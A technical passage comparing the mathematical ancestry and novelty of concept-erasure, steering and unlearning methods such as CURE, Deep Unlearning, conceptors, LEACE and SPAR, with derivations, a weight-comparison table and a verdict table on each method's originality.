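$$w = \frac{\alpha\rho}{(\alpha-1)\rho+1}.$$

A conceptor gives a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ the weight $\lambda/(\lambda+\gamma^{-2})$. If $\alpha$ is greater than 1, dividing the top and bottom of $w$ by $\alpha-1$ shows that

$$w = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\cdot\frac{\rho}{\rho+\frac{1}{\alpha-1}}.$$

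The second factor is a conceptor weight with $\gamma^{-2}=1/(\alpha-1)$, computed from the second moment divided by its trace, so $w$ is a rescaled conceptor weight. The rescaling gives a direction with all the energy a weight of exactly 1. It doubles the weights at CURE's usual setting of $\alpha=2$, but increases them by only 1 per cent at $\alpha=100$.

There is also an exact match that needs no rescaling. In *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors* (2014), Jaeger defines a conceptor matrix as any positive semidefinite matrix with singular values between 0 and 1. Jaeger also defines "aperture adaptation", which changes the aperture of an existing conceptor $K$ by a factor $g$:

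$$K \;\mapsto\; K\big(K+g^{-2}(I-K)\big)^{-1}.$$

The second moment divided by its trace meets the definition, and its eigenvalues are the shares $\rho$. Setting $g^2=\alpha$ turns each share into

$$\frac{\rho}{\rho+(1-\rho)/\alpha} = \frac{\alpha\rho}{(\alpha-1)\rho+1} = w.$$

This holds for every positive $\alpha$, including values of 1 or less, such as the 0.3 that Kodge and colleagues tried in one experiment. It also gives $\alpha$ a simple meaning, since

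$$\frac{w}{1-w} = \alpha\,\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

If we treat the share as a probability, $\alpha$ multiplies its odds. For example, a share of 10 per cent has odds of 1 to 9, and $\alpha=3$ raises these to 1 to 3, which gives a weight of 0.25.

Das Biswas and colleagues relate the weight to a different ancestor, Tikhonov regularisation, also known as ridge regression. Its weights are $\alpha\rho/(\alpha\rho+1)$, which is the conceptor formula with $\gamma^{-2}=1/\alpha$. They write that CURE's weights are not identical to these and separate important directions from unimportant ones more sharply. That is true when both formulas use the same $\alpha$. But CURE's weights at $\alpha=2$ are exactly twice the Tikhonov weights at $\alpha=1$:

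| Share of energy | CURE, $\alpha=2$ | Tikhonov, $\alpha=2$ | Tikhonov, $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The sharper separation therefore comes from stronger regularisation and a change of scale.

Deep Unlearning is the earlier method closest to CURE. The two papers use the same weight formula and the same projector, $I-P_f(I-P_r)$, and Kaushik Roy is an author of both. The first version of the CURE paper has 74 references but doesn't cite Deep Unlearning or any work on conceptors. Das Biswas and colleagues present the "Spectral Eraser" and the "Expansion Mechanism" as contributions of CURE. CURE's new contribution is to apply these formulas to token embeddings and cross-attention weights in text-to-image models.

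Conceptors had also been used in continual learning before any of these unlearning papers appeared. *Overcoming Catastrophic Interference by Conceptors* (2017) uses the conceptor formula to train on new tasks without overwriting old ones, and *CODE-CL* (2024) combines conceptors with gradient projection.

However, the match covers only part of the unlearning edit. Jaeger defined logical operations on conceptors, in which "not $K$" is $I-K$ and "$K$ and $L$" is $(K^{-1}+L^{-1}-I)^{-1}$. These operations offer a natural way to express "forget and not retain", but Deep Unlearning multiplies the matrices instead. With Deep Unlearning's usual settings for CIFAR-10, the product shrinks a direction with a 10 per cent share in both the forget and retain sets by 2 per cent, while Jaeger's "and" would shrink it by nearly 7 per cent. The product therefore protects shared directions more strongly but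 results in less forgetting.

### Verdicts

| Method | Closest ancestor | New objective? | New theorem? | New algorithm? | New application? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAL | Partial least squares | Reversed | No | Only for unpaired labels | Yes |
| LEACE | Regression residuals | Partly | Yes | Concept scrubbing | Yes |
| SPLINCE | Oblique projection in signal processing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
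| MidSteer | LEACE | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LAT | Nuisance attribute projection | No | No | No | Yes |
| SEA | Partial least squares and SAL | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| CCS | Contrastive PCA | Slightly | No | Filtering the vector | Yes |
| Conceptor steering | Jaeger's conceptors | No | No | No | Yes |
| Deep Unlearning | Gradient projection | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| CURE | Deep Unlearning | No | No | No | Yes |

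LEACE has the strongest claim to novelty because its theorem also explains why several earlier methods work. Its objective is only partly new because finding the smallest edit for each coordinate is a standard least-squares problem. SPLINCE and MidSteer build on LEACE by adding or replacing a constraint, which requires a new solution.

### What ancestry cannot show

The same mathematics has different names in psychometrics, chemistry, signal processing and machine learning, so a search for "concept erasure" will not turn up inter-battery factor analysis. A missing citation therefore does not show that researchers knew about an older method and left it out.

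Experiments can produce new findings even when a method's formula is old. Nobody could have predicted from Tucker's work that SAL would damage LLaMA's language modelling far more than LEACE does. Novelty is also a poor guide to usefulness. The difference of means is older and simpler than any method in the table, yet it steers better than LAT in several comparisons.

The algebra also doesn't determine what the directions mean in a particular network. Kodge et al. treat the strongest directions in the forget set's activations as the main candidates for deletion, unless the retain set's activations share them. You et al. argue nearly the opposite, that the top singular vectors of a model's hidden states mostly reflect generic sentence structure and that the specific content lies in weaker directions. Their method, SPAR, therefore removes the top directions from the hidden states before computing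 the loss that makes the model forget, so that training does not penalise the generic patterns.

After unlearning with SPAR, LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, kept over 98 per cent of its original response quality on harmless prompts that resembled the forget set in form but not in content. With standard unlearning methods, it kept less than 50 per cent. None of the test's harmful requests succeeded against the SPAR model. Part of this gain may come from another component of SPAR, which trains the model on versions of the forget set with the key words masked. The result still suggests that the strongest directions can contain what a model most needs to keep, which could not have been found by comparing formulas alone.
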